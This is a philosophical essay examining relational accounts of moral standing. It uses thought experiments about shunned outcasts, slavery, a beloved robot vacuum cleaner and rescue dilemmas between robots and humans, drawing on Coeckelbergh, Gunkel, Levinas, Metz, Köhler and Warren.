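The islanders' slaves keep running away, and a higher wall would solve that problem for their owners. A pragmatist will object that the wall does nothing about the slaves' own problem, and that an arrangement that needs whips and walls to last has not really settled anything. This seems right, but it assumes that a solution has to work for the slaves as well as for their owners. If standing is only what comes out of successful problem-solving, the pragmatist cannot use it to decide whose problems have to be solved.

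A critic of relationalism does not have to believe in an eternal realm of values. Torrance's argument about the gardener starts from whatever is happening inside the robot when its owner mistreats it. If the robot is in pain, that is an ordinary fact.

### Moral skill

Coeckelbergh's 2012 book contains a more promising reply, which *Reframing the Moral Status Question* (Beyer 2024) discusses as an "ethics of skill". Coeckelbergh thinks that some ways of relating to an entity are better than others, but that people have to learn which ones through practice, as they would learn a craft, and cannot find out by detached reasoning. Someone who has never slaughtered an animal does not really know what he is supporting when he eats factory-farmed meat. Coeckelbergh expects that if he tried slaughtering one, he would feel that it was wrong. Whole societies can learn in this way too, and Coeckelbergh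 says that ours has learned to respect at least some animals more than it used to.

A whole community can be bad at a skill even when everyone in it agrees that they are good at it. A village may be proud of its roofs, for example, and learn that they are badly built only when heavy snow falls. A relationalist who thinks of morality as a skill can likewise say that the islanders are bad at living with other people, however many of them there are and however long they have been doing it. He can say this without a list of properties that confer moral standing. He also doesn't need a standpoint outside every practice, since people can learn from the practice itself, as roofers learn from building roofs.

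Beyer accepts that Coeckelbergh never claims that right and wrong are a matter of opinion, but she does not think that skill solves the problem. Most people will never visit a slaughterhouse, and those who do may react differently from one another. Old habits may also soon undo the effect. She also cites Loughnan and colleagues (2010), who found that participants who had just eaten beef jerky ascribed lower moral status to a cow than those who had eaten cashews did. If what people have just eaten can change how they see a cow, their feelings may not be a reliable guide to how they should treat it.

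Coeckelbergh could accept all these doubts about how many people will acquire the skill, since a skill can exist even if most people never learn it. He has more difficulty saying what the skill is. The overseer has more practice in dealing with slaves than anyone else on the island. He can tell from a slave's walk that the man is planning to escape, and he knows how many lashes will stop him without making him unfit for work.

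Coeckelbergh would not call this moral skill. He hints at why when he writes that experience teaches us that some ways "are not good for people and their societies". But the overseer's ways have been good for the free islanders and bad for the slaves, so this test gives the right result only if the slaves are among the people whose good it measures.

In the village, snow shows that the roofs are bad whatever the villagers think of them. On the island, the obvious counterpart is the slaves' pain, their fear and the loss of their children. A relationalist may well agree, and add that people who live with the slaves and respond to them are the most likely to notice this suffering. This is a sensible view of how we find out who counts, and Coeckelbergh's slaughterhouse example supports it, but noticing someone's pain by spending time with them is not what makes the pain matter.

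Coeckelbergh's own vocabulary suggests that there is something to find out about who has moral standing. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, quote him as writing that we have emancipated slaves and women and that we "made moral progress" and now consider them human. They object to how he then asks about robots, because they think that listing slaves and women with machines dehumanises those people. The word "progress" is also a problem for him. A relationalist could mean by it only that we have moved towards what we now accept, and in that sense the islanders also made progress when they abolished their slaves' last holiday.

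### A reformer whom nobody agrees with

Marta, a free islander, comes to believe that slaves count morally. Nobody taught her this, and nobody on the island, slave or free, agrees with her yet. She says at the festival that the islanders are wronging their slaves.

If moral standing is a social fact, what she says is false, just as it would be false to say that shells are money on an island where no shop accepts them. The man who shouts her down is right, and he will remain right until she persuades enough people.

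Marta may be proposing a new social fact instead of reporting an old one, but the islanders will still ask why they should accept it. She will tell them that slaves feel pain and grieve for their children. Her proposal is arbitrary unless these are good reasons for treating slaves better for their own sake. If they are, they were good reasons before she spoke up. Having moral standing is just a matter of there being such reasons, so the slaves had it even when nobody believed they did, and Marta was right.

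A relationalist might compare Marta to someone who urges a couple to adopt an orphan. The couple can have good reasons to adopt him for his own sake, although they do not yet have parental duties towards him. But those reasons exist because the orphan already has moral standing. Adopting him gives the couple a special obligation without changing that standing.

Letting later agreement settle the matter does not help either. On that view, if Marta eventually persuades the islanders, she was right all along because she saw where her society was heading. But if they throw her into the sea to drown that evening and slavery lasts another thousand years, she was wrong. It is hard to believe that the truth of what she said depends on whether she survives to persuade them.

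A relationalist could also say that Marta made her own claim true by starting to care about the slaves. But Marta thinks she noticed a wrong that already existed, and that the slaves would have been treated just as badly, and wronged just as much, if she had never cared about them.

Criticism from within gives Marta more support. If the islanders' rule about debts implies that nobody may inherit bondage, she is right about the slaves' children by standards her neighbours accept, even before anyone agrees with her. But she would be wrong on another island with the same slaves and more consistently cruel rules. If morality is a skill, she can be right on both islands, because she may be the first person there to see the slaves' situation clearly. A relationalist who says this no longer claims that the slaves' standing depends on whether the islanders accept them. Followers of Levinas would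 say that his view can still be relational without that claim, because the slaves had always been making a demand on Marta's neighbours, who ignored it.

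## The reply that a claim holds even when it is ignored

A relationalist can reply that the islanders could ignore the slaves' demand only if the slaves were making one, but must then give up the idea that acceptance confers moral standing. He can still hold that a relation confers it, as long as those who shun someone cannot end that relation. This relation might be the demand that an outcast makes on his neighbours, a friendship he is capable of having with them, or the response he would get from better judges than they are. A more cautious relationalist can say that properties secure everyone's basic standing and relations only add to it.

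### Levinas and the demand of the other

The Germans captured Levinas in 1940, while he was serving in the French army, and put him in a forestry unit for Jewish prisoners of war. In an essay from 1975, he recalls that the guards and the local people who passed looked at the prisoners as if they were not human. A stray dog, which the prisoners called Bobby, barked with delight whenever they came back from work, and Levinas writes that the dog never doubted that they were men.

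His philosophy implies that the local people's contempt did not diminish the prisoners' moral standing. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961) he argues that another person's face makes a demand on us, above all that we not kill him, before we have decided anything about him. By "face" he means mainly the way another person confronts us as someone who is always more than we take him to be, rather than the eyes and nose. The demand binds us whether or not the other person can do anything for us in return, and it binds even those who refuse it, as murderers do.

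Gunkel and Coeckelbergh adopt this idea when they write that we have "already been called upon and obligated" before we know what the other is. This accounts well for Emil's night in the square. When he asks for help, he makes a demand on everyone who hears him, and the people who walk around him fail to meet it. The idea also fits the way people shun one another. Emil's neighbours, who would have no need to look away from a broken cart, probably keep their eyes on the ground as they pass him because looking at him would make it harder to leave him there.

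The old man up the hill, whom his village has forgotten, is a harder case because nobody hears him. Levinas can answer that we are never responsible only to the person in front of us, because there is always a "third party", someone else who is also our neighbour. He thinks we need laws and institutions because many people have claims on us at once. The old man is a third party to everyone in the village. But this does not yet explain why he counts as a third party and the boulder beside his house does not.

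Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also write that standing depends on "how we decide to respond", which is hard to combine with a demand that comes before any decision. Perhaps they mean that Emil's call obliges his neighbours to respond in some way, and that their response settles his standing. But ignoring him is a way of responding, so this would not protect him. A follower of Levinas has to say that the call obliges them to help, and that they decide only whether to comply.

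Levinas was thinking mainly of human beings. When an interviewer asked him about animals in 1986, he said he did not know whether a snake had a face, though he thought that ethics extends to all living beings, since we do not want to make an animal suffer needlessly. *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (Sætra, 2021) points out that Gunkel hopes to "break free from the gravitational pull" of Levinas's focus on human beings, so that robots can be others too.

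Without that focus, it is unclear what can make a demand. If everything we encounter can, no outcast loses his standing, but a pencil has standing too. If only the things that strike us as having a face can, the pencil has no standing, but neither do the prisoners, who did not strike the local people that way. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that language, technology and a lack of social relations "deface" animals, turning each from a "who" into a "what". If defacing a pig destroys its face, farmers can end its standing by treating it as raw material. If it only hides the face, the farmers have overlooked something, and we can ask what the pig has that the pencil lacks.

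Followers of Levinas distrust this question. They think a man who asks what entitles a drowning stranger to help before he throws a rope has already failed the stranger, even if he then throws it. This is good advice for a rescuer at a riverbank. But suppose a firefighter hears crying from two rooms and has time to reach only one. A neighbour shouts that the crying on the left comes from a talking doll, so the firefighter goes to the room on the right. The doll had no claim for her to override. Both cries were equally moving until the neighbour spoke, so a follower of Levinas has to distinguish real demands from apparent ones. The obvious way is to say that a real demand comes from someone the fire could hurt.

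A Levinasian can accept this and still hold that obligations arise between people without anyone having to infer them from a list of properties. But facts about the other would then determine who can make a demand, which is roughly what the critics have said.

### Metz and the capacity for friendship

In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Thaddeus Metz (2011) says more precisely who has a claim. He draws on a strand of sub-Saharan thought often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons, which means roughly that we become good people by living in community with others. Metz rejects the conclusion that only members of a community have moral standing, because hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement would then have none. He also rejects the early care ethics of the American philosopher Nel Noddings, which limited our duties of care to those who can respond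 to it and so left out some people with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

Metz proposes that a being has standing insofar as it is *capable* of a communal relationship, or friendship in a broad sense, with normal human beings. In such a relationship, people think of themselves as a "we", pursue shared goals, help one another for the other's sake, and care how the other's life goes. A being that can both give and receive this friendship has full standing, while one that can only receive it has partial standing. Among beings with partial standing, those that humans are much better able to befriend have more. If we could befriend dogs far more readily than mice, dogs would rank above mice, but cats might still rank with dogs even if dogs made slightly better friends. A rock has no standing because nothing can make its life go better or worse.

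Metz says that a being has the same standing even if people are unaware of it, fear it, find it disgusting or believe false things about it. These obstacles only prevent a friendship that its nature and ours would allow, and they are also the usual reasons people become outcasts. Emil's neighbours could be his friends, as some of them presumably were before the quarrel about the well, so he has full standing on the ice, as does the old man up the hill.

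Metz gives people with severe cognitive disabilities a lower standing than other human beings, because they may be unable to give friendship in his sense. He places them above animals, at the same level as extreme psychopaths. This lets him answer McMahan and Singer, who deny that a disabled person can outrank an animal with the same capacities. Metz says that she can, because human beings are better able to include her in a "we", cooperate with her and sympathise with her. But he does not give her equal standing, which Kittay wanted for her daughter.

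Metz argues that human beings are better able to befriend disabled people than to befriend animals, and his evidence is that people do much more for the disabled than for animals. This evidence depends on where and when we collect it. In Virginia in 1927, many dogs probably had more affectionate company than the inmates of the State Colony. Metz can reply that what people do is only a rough guide to what they are able to do.

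A more worrying problem is that the ability to receive friendship depends on both parties, so Metz's account protects people's standing from their neighbours' attitudes but not from a change in human nature. Suppose a virus permanently changed the human brain so that people could no longer sympathise with anyone who cannot speak. Metz might call the survivors abnormal, but in a thousand years their descendants would be the normal human beings. A woman born among them who could not speak would have less standing than an exactly similar woman has today, although she would feel cold and fear just as keenly.

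Metz's own example of intelligent aliens raises a similar difficulty. Suppose they can be friends with one another but not with us. Metz says that if he could rescue only one alien, he would have more reason to rescue one capable of friendship with humans. But aliens could use a theory like his to rank us below themselves, and it is hard to see why their theory would be worse than ours. He also leaves open whether cute animals would have higher standing than ugly ones.

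### Actual and possible relations

Sætra's objections to relationalism suggest that Metz has returned to the property-based view. Sætra imagines getting to know a Paro robot. If duties come from actual relationships, he may owe something to this Paro but owes nothing to the identical one still in its box. If they come from possible relationships, every Paro counts. But then duties depend on what Paros are like, which is the view relationalists were trying to get away from.

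Anyone who wants to protect outcasts has to base moral standing on possible relationships, because an outcast like Emil has lost his actual ones. Actual relationships are still a good source of special obligations. Sætra mentions the environmental philosopher Clare Palmer, who argues that our dealings with particular animals make us responsible for them.

Whether this brings back the property-based view depends partly on what we call a property. A mushroom can be poisonous to human beings even if nobody ever eats it, although whether it is poisonous depends on our livers as well as on the mushroom. Being a possible friend to human beings is similar. Emil has this feature when he is alone in the square, but we cannot say what it is without mentioning other people. So Metz can fairly call his view relational. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) describes him as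 deriving people's standing from properties that confer value, which she thinks conflicts with his claim that no moral conclusions follow from premises about what exists. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the property is a capacity for a relation.

On Metz's account, a being can receive friendship only if its life can go better or worse. To decide whether the robot Paro qualifies, we would have to find out whether anything is good or bad for it, which is the kind of question relationalists hoped to avoid. If nothing is, the woman who loves her Paro cannot be its friend in Metz's sense, because it has no welfare for her to care about.

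Sætra complains that relationalists who write about robots usually leave this side out. They consider how people perceive and treat a robot, and seem to regard what happens inside it as irrelevant. Relational theories about animals, he says, normally require some mutuality. Metz requires less, since a being can receive friendship without responding to it, but it must still have a life that can go well or badly. Sætra also reports that Joshua Gellers, who defends rights for robots, accepts that a relational approach must include properties to some extent, even though this brings back some of the old problems.

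### Köhler's suitable observers

Köhler suggests a different way to make standing depend on people's responses without leaving it to whoever is nearby. On one theory of colour, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Its colour depends on observers, but it is still red in the dark or when a colour-blind person looks at it. Similarly, one could say that an entity has moral standing because it would arouse moral regard in suitable observers under suitable conditions. Moral regard includes respect, affection, and distress at seeing the entity treated badly. Köhler does not claim that this is Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's official view, though he notes that Coeckelbergh alludes to the comparison with colour.

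Köhler prefers this version because he finds it implausible that standing depends on people's actual responses. If it did, slaves whose owners "harden themselves" to their suffering would have no standing, at least relative to those owners. He therefore counts only the responses people would have after fair engagement, by which he means honest dealings without preconceptions that distort what they feel.

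Emil's neighbours are not engaging with him fairly, because they have agreed not to answer him. If a traveller who sat down beside him and asked about his leg would feel for him, he has moral standing even when no traveller comes, since she would be engaging with him fairly. Marta can also be right about the slaves before anyone agrees with her, because the other islanders may all be bad observers, just as everyone in a family may be colour-blind. The view is still relational, since having moral standing means being able to arouse a certain response in others.

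It is hard to say which observers are suitable. Köhler discusses an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. They chatted and played a game, and Robovie asked for a hug. Then an adult ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Most of us would probably be upset in the child's place. But a person in another room was controlling the robot, and once someone shows us the controls, we conclude that nobody wronged Robovie, not that it had moral standing until we found out how it worked.

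The children seem to have engaged with Robovie honestly and without prejudice, so fair engagement is not enough to make someone a suitable observer. Köhler's explanation is that much moral regard involves mind-reading. We feel for someone partly by imagining what they are going through, and Robovie prompts us to do this even though it is not going through anything. A relationalist can add that observers are suitable only when their mind-reading does not misfire. But mind-reading misfires when it makes us see a mind that is not there, so we need some view about which things have minds to apply this condition.

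The Blockhead twin, with its list on a chip, supports the same conclusion. Köhler adds the "Global Brain", adapted from an example by the philosopher Ned Block. Everyone on earth gets a phone and plays the part of one neuron, calling certain numbers whenever certain others call. The calls control a robot that behaves much like a human being. If we had to either shut down this system or kill a human being, most of us would shut down the system.

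Functionalists might disagree, because they think that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states are connected to one another, to its inputs and to its outputs. They can say that the Global Brain does have a mind, and that we fail to see this only because it is so spread out. Someone who adopts their theory will probably come to see the choice as a real dilemma, even though neither the robot nor her relationship with it has changed.

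Coeckelbergh and Gunkel emphasise other influences on moral regard, such as whether an animal has a name and whether people around us eat it. A relationalist might hope to explain when our responses go wrong by these influences instead of by facts about minds. Köhler answers with the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot with a name, to which many people respond warmly. When they learn that it is little more than a chatbot with a face, they are no longer inclined to grant it moral standing. Sophia's name and place in society have not changed, so they cannot explain why people change their minds.

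Köhler leaves open whether things without minds can have standing. He allows that we might feel a kind of regard for a magnificent oak that does not involve reading its mind, but he thinks that people's regard for robots almost always does involve this. He concludes that relationalism cannot spare us difficult questions about minds. Relationalism could still be true if he is right, and a relationalist who cares more about outcasts than about avoiding the philosophy of mind could agree with him.

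She would still have to say which preconceptions distort people's responses. An overseer may say that visitors to the island are sentimental about slaves, much as we might say that the children were sentimental about Robovie. We can answer him by pointing out that slaves feel pain and Robovie does not. But if we choose our observers by whether they respond to real pain, we already seem to assume that pain matters, and their responses add nothing. Köhler himself expects relationalists to find it hard to define distortion without circularity. Distortion is easier to define for colour, because we can describe daylight and normal eyesight without first knowing which things are red.

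### A floor of properties

Emil may also keep his standing because it never came from his neighbours. In *Moral Status*, Mary Anne Warren (1997) argues that no property can be the sole criterion of standing, and she proposes seven principles. Some appeal to what an individual is like. We need a good reason to harm any living thing and a better one to hurt or kill a sentient being, and moral agents have full and equal rights. Others appeal to relations. Pets and other animals that live in communities with human beings have a stronger standing than their own properties would give them, and so do living things important to an ecosystem. The last is that we should respect the standing that other people attribute to things, as far as the other principles allow. Mary Warnock, reviewing the book, thought that using several criteria "fits with how most people actually feel".

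On this view Emil has full rights because he is a moral agent. The principles that appeal to relations apply only within the limits set by his rights, so a vote to shun him cannot reduce those rights. Popularity does not raise anyone else above him either. Lovering (2004) explains in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status* that Warren thinks standing increases with the relevant properties only up to a threshold, and that everyone past the threshold has the same full standing. Emil and the baker are both past it, so they have the same standing even if the baker has many more friends.

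Lovering doubts that there is a threshold. He imagines that we must destroy either an intelligent alien or a "quasigod", a being with the same relevant properties to a degree millions of times greater. If both had full standing, it would be fair to choose by tossing a coin, which he finds very hard to believe. But without a threshold, people with more of the relevant properties would outrank people with less, and most of us would find that much harder to accept than tossing a coin to decide whether to destroy the quasigod.

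The view is harder to defend for people whose own properties do not meet the threshold. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities can be sentient without being moral agents. Warren gives them the same rights as moral agents, but according to Lovering, she concedes that their own properties are not enough to justify this and that practical considerations are also needed.

Lovering objects that a racist could use practical considerations too. If principles based on properties come first, the racist cannot deny the full standing of black adults, since they are moral agents. But he could give full standing to white infants alone, on the grounds that this would help white people to flourish, without overriding any principle based on properties. Warren could reply that he wrongs the parents of the other infants, who are moral agents and love their children. This is a good reply for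 children who have parents, but it does not help an orphan or the disabled woman alone in the institution. Her own properties secure only the protection that any sentient being has, and the exclusion objection applies to any protection she has beyond that.

Other theories have trouble with such cases too. According to the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none has fully explained why infants and cognitively disabled people have full standing when most animals do not. One could make sentience sufficient for full standing, but then mice would have it too. Metz objects to theories like Warren's because a single ground for standing would be simpler than several. Simplicity is an advantage, but not a large one if the simpler theory gives the wrong answer about disabled people.

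A looser compromise treats the property-based view and relationalism as ways of deliberating that suit different tasks. A committee that regulates animal experiments needs a test that people with very different outlooks can accept, and sentience is a good candidate. Someone who wants to examine her own attitudes to animals may learn more from a novel, or from asking why she would never eat an animal she had named. This division is sensible, and few property theorists would object to it.

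One version of the compromise adds that a property gives a person reasons only if it matters in light of her own values and commitments. Emil's neighbours no longer care whether he is in pain, so on this version his pain may give them no reason to help him, however useful the concept of sentience is to committees elsewhere. Properties can provide a floor only if they give reasons even to people who do not care about them.

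All four views protect Emil, but they differ about the disabled woman whom the staff dislike and about Paro, if we assume that Paro feels nothing:

| What standing rests on | Why Emil keeps it | The disabled woman | Paro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand (Levinas, as Gunkel adapts him) | His neighbours can ignore his demand but cannot cancel it | Has a claim on the staff even if they ignore it | Unclear without an account of what can make a demand |
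| Capacity for friendship (Metz) | His neighbours could be his friends | Ranks above animals but below Emil | None, because its life cannot go better or worse |
| Suitable observers (Köhler) | A fair observer would feel for him | Has standing if a fair observer would feel for her | Probably none, because the observers' mind-reading misfires |
| A floor of properties (Warren) | He is a moral agent | Secure only as a sentient being | None of its own, though others should give some weight to its owner's view |

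### A different role for properties

Facts about the outcast matter in all of these views, though followers of Levinas may be reluctant to say which facts. Some critics think that relationalists who admit that such facts matter have lost the argument. Abootaleb Safdari calls Coeckelbergh's version of relationalism "superficial" because it risks slipping back into the approach it was meant to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to him, as they do to Sætra, that they never meant to abolish properties, and add that relationalism "simply alters their function".

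Relationalists can mention properties, but whether properties help an outcast depends on the function relationalists give them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe them as the outcome of our moral decisions rather than their starting point. On this account, Emil's neighbours decide to shun him and then conclude that he is a hard man who hardly feels the cold. If properties have no other function, they cannot protect him, because his neighbours will find whichever ones suit their decision. They protect him only if someone can use them to challenge the decision, for instance by pointing out that he is shivering.

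Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also borrow Kant's idea that we never know what a thing is in itself, only how it appears to us. But Kant thought that all human beings experience the world in space and time and through the same basic concepts, so appearances do not differ from one village to the next. This is why we can be wrong about what we experience and correct one another. Astronomers study only appearances in Kant's sense, and they still found out that the earth moves. If Emil's broken leg is an appearance of this kind, his neighbours can be wrong about it, and a doctor who examined him could correct them.

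Relationalists could give properties this role by saying that we find out about Emil's pain only by dealing with him, and that once we have, his pain is a reason to help him, whatever we had decided before. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would then have to withdraw their claim that social relationships decide and confer moral standing, and Nyholm would have very little left to object to.

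## The cherished vacuum robot and the ignored stranger

If moral standing depends on social relationships, household appliances can gain it and outcasts can lose it. Suppose that Ines, a widow, has owned a robot vacuum cleaner called Hubert for six years. *Social Robots and Society* compares the look of such machines to a hockey puck or a beetle. They detect furniture and steer around it. Hubert does little else, but Ines talks to it while she cooks, and she cried when its battery failed. Walter moved into the flat below a month ago. He has no family or friends, and none of his neighbours knows his surname. One night the building catches fire. Walter is lying unconscious on the stairs, and Ines has time to bring out either him or Hubert.

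Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Müller uses pencils to test whether an object that people care about would have any standing at all, and philosophers who imagine a choice between a robot and a human being usually give the robot a humanlike body or mind. A vacuum robot is a harder case for relationalists because Ines's attachment is the only thing in its favour.

Nearly everyone thinks that Ines should save Walter. Relationalists surely think so too, but they have to explain why Hubert does not outrank him.

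### Three ways of counting ties

To compare Hubert with Walter, we need a rule that determines an entity's standing from people's relationships with it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't offer one, and they would probably dislike the invented numbers below. But anyone who says that relationships decide standing has to say whose relationships count, and numbers make it easier to see what follows from each answer.

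Suppose we score each person's tie to an entity from 0 (no tie) to 10 (what a devoted parent feels for a child). Ines's tie to Hubert scores 7, and her two grown-up children are also fond of it, so their ties score 5 each. Ines and the postman have both nodded to Walter, so their ties to him score 1 each.

Under the *own-ties rule*, an entity's standing depends on the ties of whoever is choosing. For Ines, Hubert scores 7 and Walter 1. For a firefighter who has met neither, both score 0, so she has no more reason to save the man than to save the vacuum cleaner. Walter's loneliness doesn't affect his score, since he would still score 1 for Ines if he had a hundred devoted friends she had never met. For Ines, Hubert therefore ranks above almost everyone on earth.

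On the *total-ties rule*, we add up everybody's ties. Hubert scores 17 and Walter 2. People with many close ties score higher. Mrs. Adeyemi upstairs has a husband (10), three children (9 each) and six good friends (5 each), so she scores 67. Ines's son then posts films of Hubert bumping into the cat, and 400 strangers become slightly fond of it, at half a point each. Hubert now scores 217, more than three times as much as Mrs. Adeyemi. We could stop fame from mattering by counting only the strongest tie, which would put Mrs. Adeyemi at 10, Hubert at 7 and Walter at 1. She would then rank above Hubert, but Walter would still rank below it. If we kept the total and counted dislike as a negative tie, five neighbours who dislike Walter at −2 each would bring him down to −8, below an unopened vacuum cleaner, which has no ties and scores 0.

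The *endorsed-ties rule* counts only ties that society approves of. It is the closest to what Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mean by recognition. Suppose that Ines's society regards love of an appliance as a harmless oddity and gives it no weight, but gives every resident 50 points as a fellow citizen, regardless of who knows him. Walter now scores 52 and Hubert scores 0.

This is the right answer, but it depends on what the society happens to endorse. If people came to give attachments to appliances a quarter of their full weight, the famous Hubert would overtake Walter. If the society also stopped regarding Walter as a fellow citizen, perhaps because he had entered the country illegally, he would lose his 50 points, and a hundredth of the full weight would be enough for Hubert to overtake him.

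| Rule | Hubert | Walter | When Hubert ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ties | 7 for Ines, 0 for the firefighter | 1 for Ines, 0 for the firefighter | The person choosing is fonder of Hubert |
| Total ties | 17, or 217 once famous | 2 | People's ties to Hubert add up to more than 2 |
| Endorsed ties | 0 | 52 | Society gives enough weight to love of appliances, especially if it does not count Walter as a citizen |

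A relationalist might answer that standing has no degrees, so nothing can outrank anything else. But if a strong enough tie is both necessary and sufficient for standing, Hubert has it and Walter lacks it, which is no improvement. If a tie is only sufficient, Walter can have standing because he is able to suffer, and Hubert because Ines loves it. Their equal standing would then give Ines no reason to choose Walter over Hubert. To avoid this, the relationalist could say that ties confer a lower grade of standing than the ability to suffer does. That seems reasonable but needs explaining, and the obvious explanation is that nothing can go badly for Hubert.

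He could also say that ties to machines only rarely confer standing. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that in 2006 Johnny Søraker defended a relational theory under which information technology deserves moral status "at least in very special circumstances". This restriction would exclude most vacuum cleaners, but it might not exclude one that has kept a widow company for six years.

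### A volleyball and a security blanket

Sætra makes a similar point with the film *Cast Away*, in which a man alone on an island befriends a volleyball. He asks "who is to decide" whether such a tie gives the ball moral standing. Evaluating people's ties objectively would require criteria and someone to apply them, and he expects a good deal of conflict over both. If people's own feelings settle the matter instead, then a volleyball may have standing, and so may a child's security blanket.

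The castaway is alone on his island, so his own ties are the same as everyone's ties, and they count in the ball's favour. The endorsed-ties rule gives no answer unless we consult the society he left, where a volleyball is sports equipment. Towards the end of the film, the ball drifts away from his raft. He swims after it until he has to choose between the two, then goes back to the raft, sobbing and apologising. Most viewers understand his grief, and many share it, but few would accuse him of leaving a friend to drown.

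Parents who drive forty miles back to a hotel to fetch their daughter's blanket are behaving sensibly, because they are looking after her comfort. Suppose they can't find it, so they buy another just like it and wash it until it feels right, and she never notices. They may feel slightly guilty about deceiving her, but they have no reason to feel guilty about the old blanket. Ines would not accept a new vacuum cleaner in exchange for Hubert, but this does not show that anyone can wrong Hubert, any more than a widow's refusal to exchange her wedding ring for an identical one shows that anyone can wrong the ring.

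Relationalists can object that calling a conclusion absurd does not refute it. Thomas Taylor thought rights for animals were absurd, and he was wrong. The objection is a fair warning about arguments of this kind, including Müller's about pencils. But people who changed their minds about animals could point to what being flogged is like for a horse, which Taylor had ignored. Someone who defends the volleyball's moral standing can point only to the feelings of the man who lost it.

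### Partiality and the owner's loss

Critics can explain why Ines's attachment matters without saying that it gives Hubert moral standing. Her attachment gives other people reasons to act for her sake, and it may justify some partiality from her.

Müller's "derived" status covers the reasons that other people have. A neighbour who kicks Hubert down the stairs does something to Ines. Such reasons can be serious. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a relational framework for dealing with AI, cites research on companion apps in which software changes measurably worsened users' mental health. A company that sells such an app should therefore be careful how it changes it, even if the software has no inner life. *Alignment Is Not Enough* says the root of the problem is epistemic and turns to philosophers' proposed criteria for moral standing, such as sentience. But we don't need to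 settle on a criterion to see that these users were worse off.

A mother may save her own child before a stranger's because being the child's mother strengthens a claim that the child already has. Hubert has no claim for Ines's affection to strengthen, so partiality does not permit her to save him before a stranger.

Ines does have a reason to carry Hubert out, since she would miss it badly. But this reason concerns her own grief, which does not weigh much against Walter's life. Her grief would weigh more if Walter were safely outside and only his wardrobe were still inside. Ines could then reasonably take Hubert and leave the wardrobe, even if the wardrobe had cost more.

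We can test this explanation by imagining that the people with ties to Hubert and Walter are gone. If Ines, her children and the postman had all died a week before the fire, and Hubert had no admirers online, the only reason to rescue Hubert would be that someone might want a second-hand vacuum cleaner. The firefighter would still have exactly as much reason to rescue Walter as before, even though nobody who had ever nodded to him was left.

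A relationalist can use some of this. Coeckelbergh once thought that indirect reasons for treating robots well were hardly moral at all, because they concern only the person who has them. According to Müller, however, he has since taken some account of them. A relationalist could say that affection justifies partiality, but that only recognition by a society confers moral standing. He could then tell Ines that she has every right to be fond of Hubert, but that her fondness is the wrong kind of relation to give Hubert standing. This position is coherent, but it is the endorsed-ties rule again, and Walter ranks above Hubert only as long as the society recognises him. The revised relational views that protect Emil, such as Metz's, would protect Walter more reliably, because his neighbours could become friends with him, in Metz's sense, but not with Hubert.

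The reply also weakens the relationalists' case. Coeckelbergh's best examples are of people who stroke a robot dinosaur or treat a robot seal as a baby. If such affection only justifies partiality and protects the owner's interests, these examples no longer support the claim that relations confer standing, and show only that people can love things that lack it.

### Choosing between a robot and a human being

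*The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) discusses the rescue of a much cleverer robot. It starts from ubuntu, the strand of African thought that Metz also draws on, and applies it to two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is the loyal companion of a sick girl, Josie. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, can feel, and reasons better than the couple he lives with. But he reports one of them for a crime and gives their money to charity, and the other hits him with a hammer.

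Jecker and Atuire use "person" in an African sense, in which a being gains high moral standing by relating well to human beings and showing virtues such as kindness. They think that Klara is a person and Adam is not, though they do not treat Adam as a mere object and they condemn the use of the hammer. Yet Adam can suffer, and it is unclear whether Klara can. Adam's standing is lower partly because his family could not live with him, which is uncomfortably close to Emil's situation.

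Jecker and Atuire then ask whom we should save if we could save only Klara or Josie. They think that we should save Josie, other things being equal, and that a robot should do the same. Their reason is that moral standing reflects how well one can relate to *human beings*. They don't argue that humans should stick together as one family, since robots could then prefer other robots. But they also imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that can relate to Josie better than any human could. By their own measure, Klara-Q+ should come before us, yet they rank her below us because "our standpoint is a human one". This ranking supports saving Josie, but it makes being human count for more than the ability to relate to humans.

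Jecker and Atuire allow exceptions. They would save Klara rather than an unreformable Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, who destroyed human communities. Walter has destroyed nothing, but he does not take part in a community either. On many of the African accounts they draw on, human beings become persons gradually by taking part in communal life, and some never do. Walter may therefore be less of a person than Klara, and it isn't clear whether other things are then equal. Jecker and Atuire quote the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who says that a human being who is not a person is still acknowledged "as a human being, not as a beast or a tree". This gives Walter some protection because he is human, regardless of his social life.

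Jecker and Atuire write that a robotic vacuum cleaner is "a mere object" whose value is purely instrumental. They think better of the PackBots, bomb-disposal robots that American soldiers used in Iraq, because these "served communities as honorably as soldiers". They also cite a view held by the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, that beings with which a human has a relationship are objects of moral concern. Ines has a relationship with her vacuum robot, Hubert, which has served her household reliably for six years. Jecker and Atuire can still exclude Hubert by pointing out that a vacuum cleaner has no capacity to commune with anyone, but then its moral standing depends on that capacity rather than on its relationship with Ines.

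The legal scholar Kamil Mamak asks the same question in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, a paper in *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, eds., 2022). He considers how the main theories of moral standing would rank a robot and a human, then points out that legal systems already put human life first and that some require people to help a human in danger. Someone who let a stranger die to save a robot might therefore commit a crime. Mamak worries that people will hesitate as robots become more humanlike, so he recommends designing them in ways that keep human life first.

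This is useful advice for Ines, who may live in a country where leaving Walter on the stairs is an offence. But it shows only that her society's laws currently match the right ranking. Laws can also put the wrong interests first, as Missouri's did in Dred Scott's day by permitting slavery.

### What people say they would save

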